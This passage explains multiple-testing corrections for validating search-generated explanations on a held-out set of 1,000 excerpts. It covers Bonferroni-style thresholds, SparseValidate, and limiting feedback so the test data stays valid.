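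Suppose the researchers want evidence that an explanation's true accuracy is above 0.70. For a single test at the 5% level, the explanation must score at least 0.724 on the 1,000 fresh excerpts. If it fails, and they resume the search and test the next winner, the chance of a false pass grows. Ten explanations with a true accuracy of exactly 0.70 would have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass, even with a new set of 1,000 excerpts each time. Fresh data does not solve this problem for SAIA's repeated tests either.

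The solution is to fix the maximum number of tests in advance and require a higher score on each. With up to ten tests, using a significance level of 0.5% for each raises the required score to 0.737 and keeps the combined chance of a false pass to at most 5%.

With this correction, the researchers can reuse the same 1,000 excerpts, provided the only feedback to the search is that the explanation failed. The search reaches a tenth test only after nine failures in a row, so a fixed search procedure effectively determines all ten explanations before anyone looks at the test set. The ordinary correction for ten tests therefore applies. Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, extends this argument to any yes-or-no question about the held-out set, including whether $F_1$ exceeds a certain value.

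The guarantee no longer holds if the proposer receives the exact score or the misclassified excerpts. The test excerpts then become part of the scoring set, and the next winning explanation has to be tested on new ones. A separate process can keep this information hidden, as in AIRA₂, and a search log can record the number of final tests. Even after a valid pass, the reported score is slightly too high, because the search stops only when a score meets the threshold. To publish the accuracy itself, researchers need to score the final explanation on another fresh set and report the result whatever it is.
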